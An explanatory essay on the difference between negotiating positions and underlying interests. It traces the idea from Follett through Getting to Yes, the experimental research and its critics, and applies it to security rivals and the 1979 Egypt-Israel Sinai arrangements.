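# Positions and Underlying Interests in Negotiations Between Security Rivals

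## What positions and interests are

In negotiation, a position is what a party says it demands or will accept, and an interest is the need, aim or fear behind that position. Roger Fisher, a professor at Harvard Law School, and William Ury, an anthropologist, made the distinction famous in *Getting to Yes* (1981), a short handbook that tells negotiators to work on interests instead of trading demands. Their method, which they called principled negotiation, is now widely taught in law and business schools, often with examples about wages, contracts and house sales. Fisher also applied it to civil wars and hostage crises. Hostile states pose a difficulty that house sales do not, because states that fear each other may each want, among other things, to be the stronger one. The United States and China, which agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on the risks of AI, are rivals of this kind.

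### The terms

Suppose two neighbouring states disagree about army exercises near their common border. They are *security rivals*, meaning that each treats the other's military or technological strength as a possible threat. The first government's *position* is its demand that its neighbour hold no exercises within fifty kilometres of the border. Its *interest*, the reason for that demand, is to have enough warning to tell an exercise from an invasion. A *fear* is an interest described as what a party wants to prevent. Here, the government fears that an announced exercise will turn out to be the start of a surprise attack.

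Two parties' interests can be shared, tradable or opposed. A *shared interest* is an outcome that both sides want. For example, neither government wants a war that starts because someone misread a military exercise. *Tradable interests* are different wants, or different priorities among the same wants, that one agreement can serve. If the first government cares most about how far exercises are from the border and the second about how often its troops train, they can agree on exercises that are farther away and more frequent. Interests are *opposed* when satisfying one side's frustrates the other's, as when each government wants the stronger army on the border.

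The single quarrel about exercises involves all of these. Asking whether two rivals' interests are compatible is therefore of little use without also asking which interests, and how much each side cares about them.

Fisher and Ury use the term *BATNA*, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, for what a party does if the talks fail. The first government could keep an extra division on alert all year, so it has no reason to sign an agreement that leaves it worse off than that.

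### The library window

The standard illustration of the difference between positions and interests comes from *Constructive Conflict*, a conference paper by the American management thinker Mary Parker Follett (1925). In one of the smaller rooms of the Harvard library, another reader wanted the window open and Follett wanted it shut. They opened the window in the next room, where nobody was sitting.

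Follett explained that opening a window in the next room solved the dispute because she wanted to keep the north wind off herself, not to have a closed room, and the other reader wanted more air, not that particular window open. Each had demanded only one way of getting what they wanted, and another way satisfied them both. If they had compromised by leaving the original window half open, she would have had some of the draught and he would have had some of the stuffiness. *Getting to Yes* contains a version of the story in which two men quarrel over how far to open the window until a librarian applies the method in its simplest form by asking each of them why he cares.

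Follett used the window example to distinguish three ways of ending a conflict. In domination, one side wins, which is easy at first but seldom lasts. In compromise, each side gives something up. She thought this was unstable because people who have given up part of what they want will later try to get the rest. In integration, her name for what happened in the library, both sides get what they want without sacrificing anything.

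She also thought that the habit of compromise distorts the information parties give each other. In a Massachusetts wage dispute, the lowest-paid women in an industry earned about $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could take this seriously as a single raise. It was a starting point for bargaining, so the employers learned nothing from it about what the women thought they ought to have. A party's position can hide its interests even when the party would gain from revealing them.

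Her remedy was to find the real demand behind the stated one and the real motive behind the declared one, and to bring both into the open. She warned that people sometimes hide their real motives on purpose and sometimes do not know them themselves. She held that uncovering real demands and motives matters as much between nations as it does inside a firm. She claimed that people could often, though not always, integrate where they now compromise.

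### From labour talks to *Getting to Yes*

Forty years later Richard Walton and Robert McKersie, who named Follett among their predecessors, turned such observations into a theory. Their book, *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), distinguishes two activities within the same talks. In distributive bargaining, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the book, one side's gain is necessarily the other's loss, as when the sides argue over the size of a raise. Integrative bargaining is joint problem-solving that leaves both sides better off. *Robert McKersie*, a profile from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, gives the example of a union that accepts a smaller raise in return for better health benefits. The profile names two sources of such gains, shared interests and trades on issues where the parties' interests differ, whereas distributive bargaining deals with opposed interests.

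Finding a trade and bargaining for good terms interfere with each other. To find the trade, the union has to let the employer know how much it values health benefits, and the employer can then demand more in return for them.

Walton and McKersie described two further processes. Attitudinal structuring shapes how the parties regard each other, including whether they trust each other. Intraorganizational bargaining takes place within each side, among people who want different things from the same talks. Both matter when the parties are governments, since an army and a foreign ministry may give different answers to the librarian's question. *The Evolution of the Behavioral Theory in the Workplace*, an introduction to a group of later studies, points out that Walton and McKersie saw that their theory could be extended this way and added a chapter on international relations and civil rights.

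Fisher had been writing about international conflict for years before he co-wrote *Getting to Yes*. The Program on Negotiation's *Books by Roger Fisher* lists a 1969 handbook that advised governments to put a "yesable" proposition to an opponent and a 1972 book on peace between Israel and the Arab states. Fisher had war in mind from the start, so principled negotiation was not an office technique that somebody later extended to war.

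The method has four rules, which Program on Negotiation's *What is Principled Negotiation?* sets out in much the same words as the book:

1. Separate the people from the problem: deal with emotions and personalities apart from the matter in dispute.
2. Focus on interests, not positions: look past fixed demands to the needs, wants and motives underneath them.
3. Invent options for mutual gain: come up with a wide range of possible agreements before choosing one.
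4. Insist on using objective criteria: settle disagreements by standards such as fairness, efficiency or scientific merit, and not by who pushes harder.

### What Fisher and Ury claim

Fisher and Ury's central claim is narrower than its reputation. They write: "Behind opposed positions lie shared and compatible interests, as well as conflicting ones." By compatible interests they mean roughly what "tradable" means above, wants that differ but don't conflict. They add that in many negotiations a close look will reveal more shared and compatible interests than opposed ones. They do not claim in either sentence that all interests are compatible, or that asking "why?" often enough will resolve every dispute.

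Opposed demands do not prove that the two sides' interests are opposed, although people who hear such demands tend to conclude that they are. Nor do they prove that the interests are compatible. Fisher and Ury's fourth rule, to use objective criteria, would be of little use if looking behind positions always revealed agreement, and they open their chapter on it by conceding that negotiators will almost always face conflicting interests, however well they understand each other. The BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement) also allows for such conflict, since a party can use it to judge when to walk away.

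Fisher and Ury said that rivals would have some opposed interests, so finding one does not refute their claim. Finding a shared interest also does not show that a deal is possible, because each side must prefer the whole package to its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), and the opposed interests may outweigh everything else in the package.

Fisher applied the claim to a civil war when he worked in El Salvador in the late 1980s. Danny Ertel, who worked with him there, describes this in a tribute to Fisher in *In Memoriam* (Bordone et al., 2013). They advised both the government and the rebels of the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), whose positions were incompatible. The government insisted that the rebels lay down their arms before anyone discussed reform of the courts, elections or land ownership. The rebels refused to discuss an end to the fighting without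 first getting reforms to the courts and elections and a commitment to redistribute land.

Fisher and Ertel wrote a memo with a chart for each side, listing what its leaders would face if they accepted or refused the other side's demand. If the rebel command accepted, it would give up its guns with nothing to show for the war and might lose its own supporters. If President Alfredo Cristiani accepted, he would be agreeing to reform "via bullets rather than ballots" and might bring on a military coup. If they refused, each side's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA) was to go on fighting and hope for a better offer.

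The rebels had thought Cristiani's demand proved he was not serious about peace. When they read his chart, they laughed at the trouble he would be in if he agreed to their demand. They then read with interest the memo's proposal to discuss security, politics and civil society in parallel, without preconditions. The government received the same memo, but its officials stopped reading after the opening, which gave the rebels' reasons for refusing Cristiani's demand. The advisers then found it harder to get permission to enter the country.

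We can't tell how much the memo contributed to peace, because the source is a colleague's recollection and the formal talks that followed had a United Nations mediator. The episode is better evidence that a party at war can mistake the other side's fear for bad faith, and can correct the mistake when someone explains the fear. The memo did not resolve the hardest conflict of interest, which was that each side wanted to govern El Salvador or to stop the other from governing it alone. Ertel recalls that Fisher pressed both sides to address this by designing courts and elections that would seem fair no matter who won the votes.

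### What is different between states

The Salvadoran parties could accept that advice because they were going to live in one country, under one set of courts. Two rival states have no authority above them that can make them keep an agreement, a condition that political scientists call anarchy. If one secretly breaks an arms limit, the other can protest, retaliate or leave the agreement, but it can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both have consented to the court's jurisdiction. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, which include the United States and China, can veto action against itself. A promise between great powers is therefore about as reliable as each side's continuing reasons to keep it.

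In *Improving Compliance with International Law* (1981), as the Program on Negotiation summarises it, Fisher argued that force and sanctions are often less useful for changing a government's behaviour than the kind of influence the federal government uses when an American state is accused of violating the constitution. He had a point, since governments keep many agreements that nobody could force them to keep. But the comparison favours his argument, because American states accept the federal courts and do not arm themselves in case the federal government attacks.

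The second difference is that a state may be able to turn what it gains today into military power later. In the library, the fresh air from the window next door did not help the other reader win the next argument, and a union with better health benefits is not much more dangerous to the company. But a state that grows richer from a trade agreement can buy warships with the money, and one that acquires a method for making better computer chips can put the chips in missiles. An agreement can thus leave both rivals better off but one of them more frightened, because that state looks at relative gains, meaning how much the other side gained by comparison.

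No higher authority protects security rivals from each other, so each must rely on its own strength if an agreement breaks down. This makes a rival's lead in strength matter more. A government may want to be stronger than its rival simply as insurance, without any wish to attack, but the two cannot both have that insurance at once.

Fisher had counted power among a party's interests before he and Ury published their book. According to the Program on Negotiation, his *International Crises and the Role of Law* (1978) compared a party to a conflict with a poker player who has three kinds of interest to weigh. These are victory, which is getting its way in the present dispute; peace, in the sense of stable and sensible rules of the game; and power, the ability to get what it wants in the future. Between rivals, power is largely relative because it depends heavily on how well the other side can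 resist. By Fisher's account, then, the interest behind a position may be a wish for power.

Suppose a government demands that no military exercises take place within fifty kilometres of its border with a neighbour. If a mediator asked why, a truthful answer would be that it wants the neighbour's army to stay badly trained and far from the frontier. No alternative arrangement could satisfy both governments' interests, because the first government's interest is in the neighbour's weakness. It is unclear what looking behind positions for interests can offer when one side's interest is to be stronger than the other.

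## How looking behind positions produces agreements

Two governments may both demand a border zone without military exercises, one because it wants its neighbour weak and the other because it only wants warning of an attack. Negotiators can use Fisher and Ury's method to find out which interest is behind the demand, and then to write an agreement around any interests that make one possible. The method has a few definite steps, and negotiators can go wrong at each.

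### From a demand to a draft

When state A demands the fifty-kilometre zone, the negotiator for its neighbour, B, starts by asking why A wants it. Fisher and Ury suggest asking the other side directly, while making clear that the purpose is to understand the demand, not to make them defend it. If A's officials won't answer, B has to infer the reason from the demand itself. An armoured column needs a couple of hours to cover fifty kilometres, so A may want those hours as warning. If A had instead asked B to stop all military exercises on B's territory, warning would be a poor explanation, and B would have better grounds to suspect that A wants B's army untrained.

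B's negotiator then asks why A has not accepted an offer B has already made. Suppose B offered to announce every exercise a week ahead, and A refused. B's government sees its offer as generous and the refusal as bad faith. Fisher and Ury advise identifying the person on the other side whose decision matters and working out what choice that person thinks they face. If B can't say what decision it wants from A's defence minister, the minister probably doesn't know either.

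Fisher and Ury look behind a position by charting the other side's "currently perceived choice". The negotiator writes the decision at the top, in words the other side's leader would use, and lists underneath what that leader expects to follow from a yes and from a no. Their example, from 1980, is a leader of the Iranian students who were holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran, deciding whether to press for the hostages' immediate release. As he sees it, if he says yes, he sells out the revolution, his rivals call him pro-American, and Iran looks weak and gets neither the Shah nor its frozen money. Sanctions might end, but nobody can promise him that. If he says no, people praise him, the television cameras stay, and the hostages give Iran some protection against an American attack. The economy will go on suffering, but he can still release the hostages later.

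The last entry in the chart helps explain why the student leader would say no. He lost little by refusing, because he could still say yes next month, whereas he could not take back a yes. Fisher and Ury argued that Washington was asking for a decision that hardly anyone in his place would have made, and that it had to change what it was asking. They did not conclude that the United States should have given in. The memo that Fisher and Ertel wrote in El Salvador contained similar charts.

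For A's defence minister, the chart might read as follows. If he accepts a week's notice in place of the zone, he gives up a demand in return for a promise from an army he distrusts, and he will be blamed if tanks ever cross under cover of an announced exercise. If he refuses, he goes on paying for an extra division on alert, but he can still accept next year. B can see from this that two weeks' notice would not help, because the minister would still have no way to check what B's army was doing. An offer to let A's officers watch the exercises would make accepting less risky for him, and it might require little of B.

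The chart is still B's guess about A. If the guess is wrong, B may waste concessions on a fear that nobody in A has.

Next, B's negotiator lists the interests on both sides and ranks them. The list has to cover more than one person, because A's army may care about warning, its finance ministry about the cost of the extra division, and its president about not seeming to back down before an election. The list shows what an agreement might contain, but the ranking matters more because the negotiator needs it to tell what one side would give up to get something else.

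The negotiators then draft proposals. Fisher and Ury tell them to separate inventing options from deciding on them, so that an official can suggest an idea without anyone treating it as a concession. They also suggest varying the strength of an agreement, since two sides that cannot agree on a permanent arrangement may accept a provisional or partial one. The draft should be a text the other leader could sign without changes. In this dispute, B might offer to hold its large exercises at least fifty kilometres back, in return for holding as many as it likes. A's officers could watch any exercise above a certain size, and the arrangement would lapse after two years unless both sides renewed it.

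Fisher and Ury's drafts are packages because, if A and B settled one clause at a time, they would probably split the difference on distance and then on the number of training days. Each would give up half of what it cared about in return for half of something it didn't care about.

### Where joint gains come from

Sometimes a package leaves both sides better off because they want the same thing. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes a company that wants its employees better trained so that it can move them between jobs, while the employees want the training for job security. Both sides should choose the most training. But an employee who assumes that management will resist may ask for less than either side wants.

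Fisher and Ury put more weight on differences. They illustrate this with the nursery rhyme about Jack Sprat, who could eat no fat and whose wife could eat no lean. The simplest difference is one of priorities, such as A's preference for distance over frequency. Differences in forecasts, attitudes to risk and timing can also produce gains, though in different ways.

Suppose a gas field lies under the border between A and B. A's geologists expect it to hold 100 units of gas, and B's expect 60. The two governments could split the gas equally, or they could agree that B takes 60 per cent of the first 60 units and A takes 80 per cent of anything beyond that. B would expect 36 units from the second agreement rather than 30 from an equal split, and A would expect 56 rather than 50. Because their forecasts differ, both governments have reason to prefer the second agreement when they sign it.

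Only one of the forecasts can be right, however. If the field holds 100 units, B ends up with 44, six fewer than an equal split would have given it. If it holds 60, A ends up with 24, also six fewer. Both parties expected to gain from the deal, but once the field is empty, one will have gained only what the other lost.

An agreement about risk can give both sides a lasting gain. If A has a small treasury and fears a year without revenue, B can guarantee it a fixed annual payment and keep the rest, which will vary from year to year. A gives up a little revenue on average in return for a predictable income, and B, which can withstand a bad year, earns a little more. An agreement about timing works similarly. A government with debts to pay before an election may take a larger share of the early gas and let its more patient neighbour have a larger total later on.

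Each of these deals on the gas field requires someone to deliver later. A can take the early gas and then break the agreement, and no court can enforce it. Trades on priorities are easier for security rivals because the two sides can often exchange what they want at the same time, or in steps small enough that neither loses much if the other stops.

### Two states, two issues

Some arithmetic makes it clearer when a difference in priorities helps. Suppose each government spreads 100 points over the two issues in the border dispute, according to how much it cares about each. A puts 80 on the distance of exercises from the border and 20 on their frequency. B puts 20 on distance and 80 on frequency. Assume also that the two can divide either issue in any proportion, and that getting half of what it wants on an issue earns a government half the points.

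If they split both issues down the middle, A gets 40 for distance and 10 for frequency, which makes 50. B gets 10 and 40, also 50. If A gets its way entirely on distance and B entirely on frequency, each gets 80. Both do better without either becoming more generous, because each concedes only the issue it values less.

If B instead gave distance 80 points and frequency 20, as A does, splitting both issues evenly would still give each of them 50. But if A took distance and B took frequency, A would get 80 and B would get 20. Shifting any share of either issue from one to the other would take as many points from one as it gave the other, so every division would add up to 100 and the two could no longer both do better than 50.

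Most disputes probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose B puts 70 points on distance and 30 on frequency, while A puts 80 on distance. A can concede frequency and a third of the distance issue. B then gets 30 plus about 23, and A gets two-thirds of 80, so each ends up with roughly 53, about three points more than from an even split of both issues. Two general staffs that train against the same weapons may well rank their worries alike, in which case trading one issue for another will gain them little.

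Governments do not publish how much weight they give each issue. Bazerman recommends a method of finding out that needs little trust, which is to make several offers at once, all equally good for the side making them, and watch which one the other side dislikes least. For example, A can write three offers, each worth 60 points to itself.

| A's offer | Worth to A | Worth to B if B weighs distance 20, frequency 80 | Worth to B if B weighs distance 80, frequency 20 |
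|---|---|---|---|
| A gets three-quarters of what it wants on distance and nothing on frequency | 60 | 85 | 40 |
| A gets five-eighths on distance and half on frequency | 60 | 47.5 | 40 |
| A gets half on distance and everything on frequency | 60 | 10 | 40 |

If B's priorities are the reverse of A's, B will readily accept the offer worth 85 points to it and reject the one worth 10. If B's priorities are the same as A's, it has no reason to prefer any of the three offers and will complain about all of them. If B reacts honestly, A therefore learns which situation it is in, but not how to change it. Asking B why it wants distance may reveal that B gives distance 80 points, but it won't lower that to 20.

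The two governments can add issues to the agenda. If B badly wants access to A's ports and A hardly minds granting it, adding port access as a third issue allows a trade that wasn't possible with the first two. That works only when such an issue exists and both sides are willing to link it to their security.

Two states with identical priorities may still have good reason to sign an agreement. Because their priorities match, they cannot trade issues in a way that leaves both better off than an equal split, but both may still do better than they would without an agreement. Suppose that without one, each keeps an extra division on alert and ends up with the equivalent of 30 points. Any settlement that gives each state more than 30 points is then better for both, though they still have to agree on how to divide the total.

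### What negotiators miss in experiments

Psychologists have tested how well people find such gains. In the usual experiment, two people play roles such as buyer and seller, or employer and recruit. Each gets a private table that assigns points to every outcome on every issue. The researchers design the tables to allow a joint gain, either by giving the players different priorities or by including an issue on which both score highest with the same outcome. They can then compare each pair's agreement with the agreements that were possible.

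*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies in which most negotiators began by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. People learned otherwise as they talked, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. A substantial number never noticed that they and their partner wanted exactly the same thing on some issue.

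Thompson and Hastie distinguished two errors. Someone who makes the fixed-sum error assumes that whatever the other side gains must come out of their own share. In the border dispute, A would make this error if it believed its neighbour's weights were 80 and 20 when they were actually 20 and 80. Someone who makes the incompatibility error assumes a conflict on an issue where there is none. The two errors turned out to be unrelated, so a negotiator who has learned to look for trades may still haggle over something the other side would gladly give.

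Negotiators who started with the wrong belief could still do well. In Thompson and Hastie's *Judgment Tasks and Biases in Negotiation*, a companion paper from the same year, participants said what they were thinking as they negotiated. Novices who did well differed from those who did badly in whether they could drop the false belief early. That supports asking "why?" at the start of talks, before each side has built its case on a misreading of the other.

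Bazerman reports how often negotiators failed to notice that they agreed in a simulation run by Leigh Thompson, the psychologist who co-wrote both papers. Each pair negotiated eight issues and had identical preferences on two of them. Even so, 39 per cent of the pairs failed to settle on the outcome they both preferred for at least one of those two issues. Many of those who did settle on it believed they had beaten the other side.

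Thompson and Hrebec (1996) pooled 32 experiments in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* and found such agreements throughout. A lose-lose agreement is worse for both people than another that was readily available. People sometimes accept a worse outcome even when they realise that their interests are compatible. This is awkward for Fisher and Ury, because asking questions can correct a misjudgment but won't help people who already know their interests are compatible and compromise anyway.

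Opening demands may be part of the reason. In *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation*, O'Connor (1997) found that pairs tended to exchange information to settle issues suited to trading, but that on issues where both wanted the same thing, the outcome depended largely on their first offers. A person who opens with half of what she wants, to seem reasonable, may get half from a partner who would have given her all of it. Follett made a related complaint about the $22.40 wage demand.

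Goodwill helps only under some conditions. De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon (2000), in *Influence of Social Motives on Integrative Negotiation*, combined 28 studies to compare negotiators who cared about both sides' results with those who cared only about their own. Those who cared about both were less contentious, solved more problems and reached higher joint outcomes, but only if they were also reluctant to yield, or if the researchers had not established how reluctant they were. When both negotiators yielded easily, caring about the partner made no difference. A plausible explanation is that considerate people who give way quickly agree on the first fair-looking split and stop searching, much as Follett would have done by accepting a half-open window. The results also varied with how the studies recruited subjects and counted pairs that reached no agreement.

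Security rivals usually have plenty of reluctance to yield but little concern for how the other side does. They can also hurt each other, a condition the usual negotiation experiment leaves out. In *Social motives and trust in integrative negotiation*, De Dreu, Giebels and Van de Vliert report two studies on "the disruptive effects of punitive capability". They predicted that even cooperative negotiators would trust each other less and reveal less about their priorities if each could punish the other. If this prediction holds for states, the governments with the most to gain from revealing their priorities are among the least likely to do so.

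This evidence has serious limits when applied to governments. The subjects were mostly students, who negotiated for an hour or so with no history between them and no parliament to face afterwards. A government has months, and specialists who may spot in a week what a student misses in an afternoon. A more important difference is that the researchers assigned the payoffs, so they knew that a joint gain existed and could call it an error when a pair missed it. Nobody has such a table of payoffs for two states. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people overlook joint gains that exist, but they don't show how often such gains exist between rivals. A student's partner also cannot spend her points on an army, so a student who begrudges her those points is making a mistake, while a defence minister who begrudges a rival's gains might not be.

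An experiment on arms control is closer to negotiations between states. In a 1990 study that Bazerman reports, the psychologists Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people to judge an arms reduction proposal. They told one group, truthfully, that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made it, and let the other group think it came from President Ronald Reagan. Of those who knew it was Gorbachev's, 56 per cent thought it strongly favoured the Soviet Union, 28 per cent thought it favoured both sides equally and 16 per cent thought it favoured the United States. Of those who thought it was Reagan's, 27 per cent said it favoured the Soviet Union, 45 per cent both sides equally and 27 per cent the United States.

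The terms were the same for both groups, so at least some of these people were judging the proposal by its author. They were bystanders, not negotiators. Their reaction was partly reasonable, since a rival's willingness to propose something is some evidence about whom it helps. But the share who saw an advantage for the enemy doubled, which is a large effect for a change in the named author. A government that drafts an excellent package may do better to let a third party present it.

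Congressman Floyd Spence turned the same suspicion into a rule. He reasoned that the Russians would sign a Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) treaty only if it was in their interest, and in that case "it can't be in our best interest". Bazerman treats this as a textbook case of assuming a fixed pie. The inference fails as a general rule because a treaty might spare both countries the cost of missiles that neither wanted to build. It would hold if all that mattered to each country was its strength compared with the other's. Bazerman does not consider whether Spence believed that, and no experiment with assigned points could show whether he would have been wrong.

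### The argument over dividing the gain

Finding a joint gain does not settle who gets it. James J. White, a law professor at the University of Michigan, made this his main objection to Fisher and Ury's *Getting to Yes* in a 1984 review. He agreed that many negotiators are bad at solving problems together, but he thought the hardest part of almost every negotiation is the one where each side wants more at the other's expense. In his view, Fisher and Ury wrote as though a clever enough negotiator could avoid that part. He also doubted their remedy, objective criteria, which he thought were often just persuasive rationalisations.

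The states with opposite priorities illustrate White's complaint. Their trade gives each 80 points, but A could demand everything on distance and three-eighths of the frequency issue too. A would then get 87.5 points and B would get 50, which is no worse for B than splitting everything equally. B can make the equivalent demand. The two can therefore still quarrel over their joint gain after finding it. Researchers usually measure the joint total, which doesn't determine who ought to win.

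Fisher replied in the same journal that White was describing how people negotiate, while Fisher was giving advice on how they should. He argued that two parties can treat a distributional problem as a shared one. They want different amounts, but both want to avoid a ruinous fight, so they have a common interest in a fair procedure. He acknowledged that the book was open to criticism, and mentioned that he had torn a copy in half in front of a class to make that point.

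White is right that the conflict remains, and Fisher's answer implies as much, since a shared problem about how to divide something is still about dividing it. Fisher is right that the way people divide things can itself do harm. A's extra 7.5 points would mean a loss of 30 for B, and if B walks out over that demand, A loses far more than it hoped to gain. White also overstated how much the book leaves out. *The Over-Emphasis on Integrative Negotiation Pedagogy*, a post on a blog for teachers of dispute resolution, points out that two of Fisher and Ury's best-known tools, objective criteria and the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), are for dividing value. The post favors the view of negotiation scholars David Lax and James Sebenius that any negotiation involves both creating value and claiming it.

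It is more doubtful that Fisher's fair procedure would work between rivals. Soon after White's review, the philosopher David Luban observed in *Bargaining and Compromise* (1985) that if several standards are available, as Fisher and Ury admit, each party will favour one that suits it, and the talks will stick on which to use. Suppose A and B agree to limit their armies fairly. A, which has the larger population, will propose equal numbers of soldiers per citizen, and B, which has the longer frontier, will propose equal numbers per kilometre of frontier. Luban thought that appeals to principle work only among people who already share a framework of norms. Two hostile governments may share some norms, such as equal treatment of sovereign states, but those norms seldom determine how large each army should be.

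Objective criteria also do little for the weaker party when the stronger one can walk away. In Luban's example, someone offers Rich and Poor $1,000 on condition that they agree how to divide it. Rich offers Poor $100 and threatens to walk away otherwise. Poor needs the money and accepts. An equal split is the obvious objective criterion, but Rich can ignore it because Rich can afford to get nothing. William McCarthy, a British scholar of industrial relations, similarly complained in 1985 that Fisher and Ury had neglected power struggles in which a negotiator needs to prevail. In reply, Fisher accepted some of McCarthy's criticisms and wrote that the book "probably overstates the case against positional bargaining".

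Luban also asked why a party should help to enlarge the total when doing so leaves it worse off. In one outcome, A gets 2 and B loses 2. In another, each gets 1. The second has the larger total, but A does worse in it. Luban inferred that A would need some sense of community with B to choose it. That seems too strong, because B could compensate A. If B handed over 1.5 points in the second outcome, for instance, A would have 2.5 and B would lose only 0.5, so self-interest would be enough for both to prefer it. But A has to believe that B will hand over the points, and between states nobody will enforce that promise. For security rivals, the obstacle is therefore often a lack of enforcement rather than the lack of solidarity Luban saw.

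Expectations about how gains will be divided can also undermine the search for them. *Integrative Negotiation* (Chang, Hwang and Krasa 2024) presents an economic model with two stages, in which the parties first look together for ways to increase what they can share and then bargain over it. In the model, the two stages interact in complex ways. One possible explanation is that if A expects B to take nearly everything they find, A has little reason to help look, and even less to explain what it values. So a negotiator cannot safely leave White's problem, how to divide the gains, until the end of the talks.

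### The argument over how often gains exist

Gerald Wetlaufer, another law professor, attacked an assumption that White had left unchallenged. In *The Limits of Integrative Bargaining* (1996), he argued that opportunities for joint gain are much rarer than teachers of negotiation say. He examined the conditions under which each of the differences that are supposed to produce such gains does so. Parties with different priorities may have nothing to exchange, and parties with different forecasts may be unwilling to bet on them. Some gains, like the one from the gas field, last only until it becomes clear whose forecast was right.

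Wetlaufer argued that if joint gains are rarer than teachers had claimed, negotiators have a selfish reason to be open less often, and people who want them to behave well have to argue for it on ethical grounds. He was answering teachers who had reasoned that joint gains are nearly everywhere and that negotiators find them by being open, so even selfish people should be honest. For rivals, this means a government can't assume that the gains from revealing its priorities will outweigh the risks.

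Bazerman, by contrast, writes that only a small percentage of negotiations are purely about dividing a fixed amount. He is thinking of business, where a contract covers delivery, service, financing and timing as well as price. Neither he nor Wetlaufer gives a count that would settle how often joint gains are available, and the laboratory studies can't provide one because the experimenters built the joint gains into them. Wetlaufer's reasoning is stronger, though, because a negotiation can cover many issues without the parties weighing them differently, as in the example of the two states with the same 80 and 20.

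The number of such opportunities might not be the right measure. The blog post *Against Integrative Bargaining* takes its title from a talk in which the law professor Russell Korobkin argued along similar lines. Sean Nolon of Vermont Law School commented in response that such opportunities may be infrequent but have a disproportionate effect, so he spends much of his teaching on how to recognise them. *Problems with Teaching "Integrative" Negotiation* reports a different objection, from Sebenius, to sorting negotiations into two types. He says that people confuse the issue being negotiated with the way negotiators handle it. Even when the issue is a sum of money, negotiators can discuss when it is due and who bears the risk, as well as how to divide it.

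Sebenius's objection weakens any claim that joint gains are inherently rare, since negotiators sometimes find one in an issue that looked hopeless, but it doesn't show that they are everywhere. A government can look for a trade without first settling how common joint gains are, because the search is usually a small burden compared with an arms race or a war. If B turns out to have the same priorities as A, A has lost some weeks and revealed its priorities to a rival, and the two governments still have to decide how much each of them gets.

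## Two security cases: Sinai and nuclear test inspections

*Getting to Yes* contains two examples of negotiations between armed rivals, each about a paragraph long. Fisher and Ury present the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel as a success of looking behind positions to the underlying interests, and the failure of talks under President John F. Kennedy to ban all nuclear tests as the result of not doing so. The diplomatic record supports most of their account of Sinai and about half of their account of the test ban.

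### Land for Egypt, distance for Israel

Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula, the Egyptian desert between the Suez Canal and Israel, in the Six-Day War of 1967. In September 1978, President Jimmy Carter brought Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, to Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. Egypt's position was that Israel must return all of Sinai, while Israel's was that it would keep part of it, where it had built settlements and air bases. People had repeatedly drawn maps dividing the peninsula, but Egypt would accept none of them.

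In Fisher and Ury's account, Egypt's interest was sovereignty over land that had been Egyptian since the pharaohs, and Israel's was security, which meant keeping Egyptian tanks off its border. The historian Kenneth Stein supports their account of Egypt's interest. In *Origins and Diplomacy from the October 1973 War*, he calls the full return of Sinai Sadat's most important national objective and a necessary step towards regaining the dignity Egypt lost in 1967. That helps explain why the maps dividing the peninsula failed, since a partial return would not have restored that dignity. Israel's fear was also well founded, because in October 1973 Egypt had attacked by surprise and moved about a thousand tanks across the canal within days.

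Sadat and Begin signed the treaty in Washington in March 1979. Egypt got back the whole peninsula but accepted limits on the forces it could keep there. The security annex, printed in the United Nations' *Egypt-Israel peace treaty* (1979), divides Sinai into three zones from west to east and adds a fourth on Israel's side of the border.

| Zone | Location | Ground forces allowed | Most soldiers allowed |
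|---|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai, beside the canal | One Egyptian mechanised division with up to 230 tanks, 126 artillery pieces and 480 armoured personnel carriers | 22,000 |
| B | Central Sinai | Four Egyptian border battalions with light weapons and wheeled vehicles | 4,000 |
| C | Eastern Sinai, along the Israeli border and the Gulf of Aqaba | United Nations forces, and Egyptian civil police with light weapons | No Egyptian soldiers |
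| D | A strip of Israel along the border | Four Israeli infantry battalions with up to 180 armoured personnel carriers, but no tanks or artillery | 4,000 |

Egyptian combat aircraft may fly only over Zone A and Israeli ones only over Zone D, and neither country may build a military airfield in any of the zones.

These limits made a surprise attack much harder. Egypt's nearest tanks would be more than a hundred kilometres from Israel and would have to cross two tank-free zones to attack. Israel depends on reservists, who need a day or two to reach their units, so it cared a great deal about having early warning. It also would not have to guess what a column of tanks in central Sinai meant, because the column would already be a violation.

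Egypt gave up less than Israel gained. Egypt could run the towns, police the roads and fly its flag up to the border without keeping an armoured division there. Fisher and Ury are a little generous when they describe the result as complete Egyptian sovereignty, since most states may post their armies anywhere in their own territory. Egypt accepted this limit as part of a trade, which was possible because Egypt cared more about owning the land, while Israel, in the end, cared more about where Egypt's tanks stood.

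### Monitors and a timetable

The treaty provided for United Nations personnel to check where each side's forces were, so neither government had to rely on the other's word. They would run checkpoints and patrols, inspect all four zones at least twice a month, and carry out an extra inspection within 48 hours if either side asked. They would report their findings to both governments. They would come from countries without a permanent seat on the Security Council, which kept American and Soviet troops out.

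Israel had reason to worry about how long the monitors would stay, because in May 1967, three weeks before the war, Egypt had told United Nations peacekeepers to leave Sinai, and they left. The 1979 treaty therefore forbids either side to ask for the monitors' removal. Unless both governments agree otherwise, the monitors can leave only if the Security Council approves, with all five permanent members voting in favour.

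The Security Council never sent the force, because the Soviet Union opposed the treaty. Carter had foreseen this and promised, in letters to Sadat and Begin, to arrange an acceptable alternative if the United Nations failed to act. *The Egyptian-Israeli Peace Treaty*, published by the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), includes the letters. The MFO, an independent body that includes American troops, took on the job in 1982.

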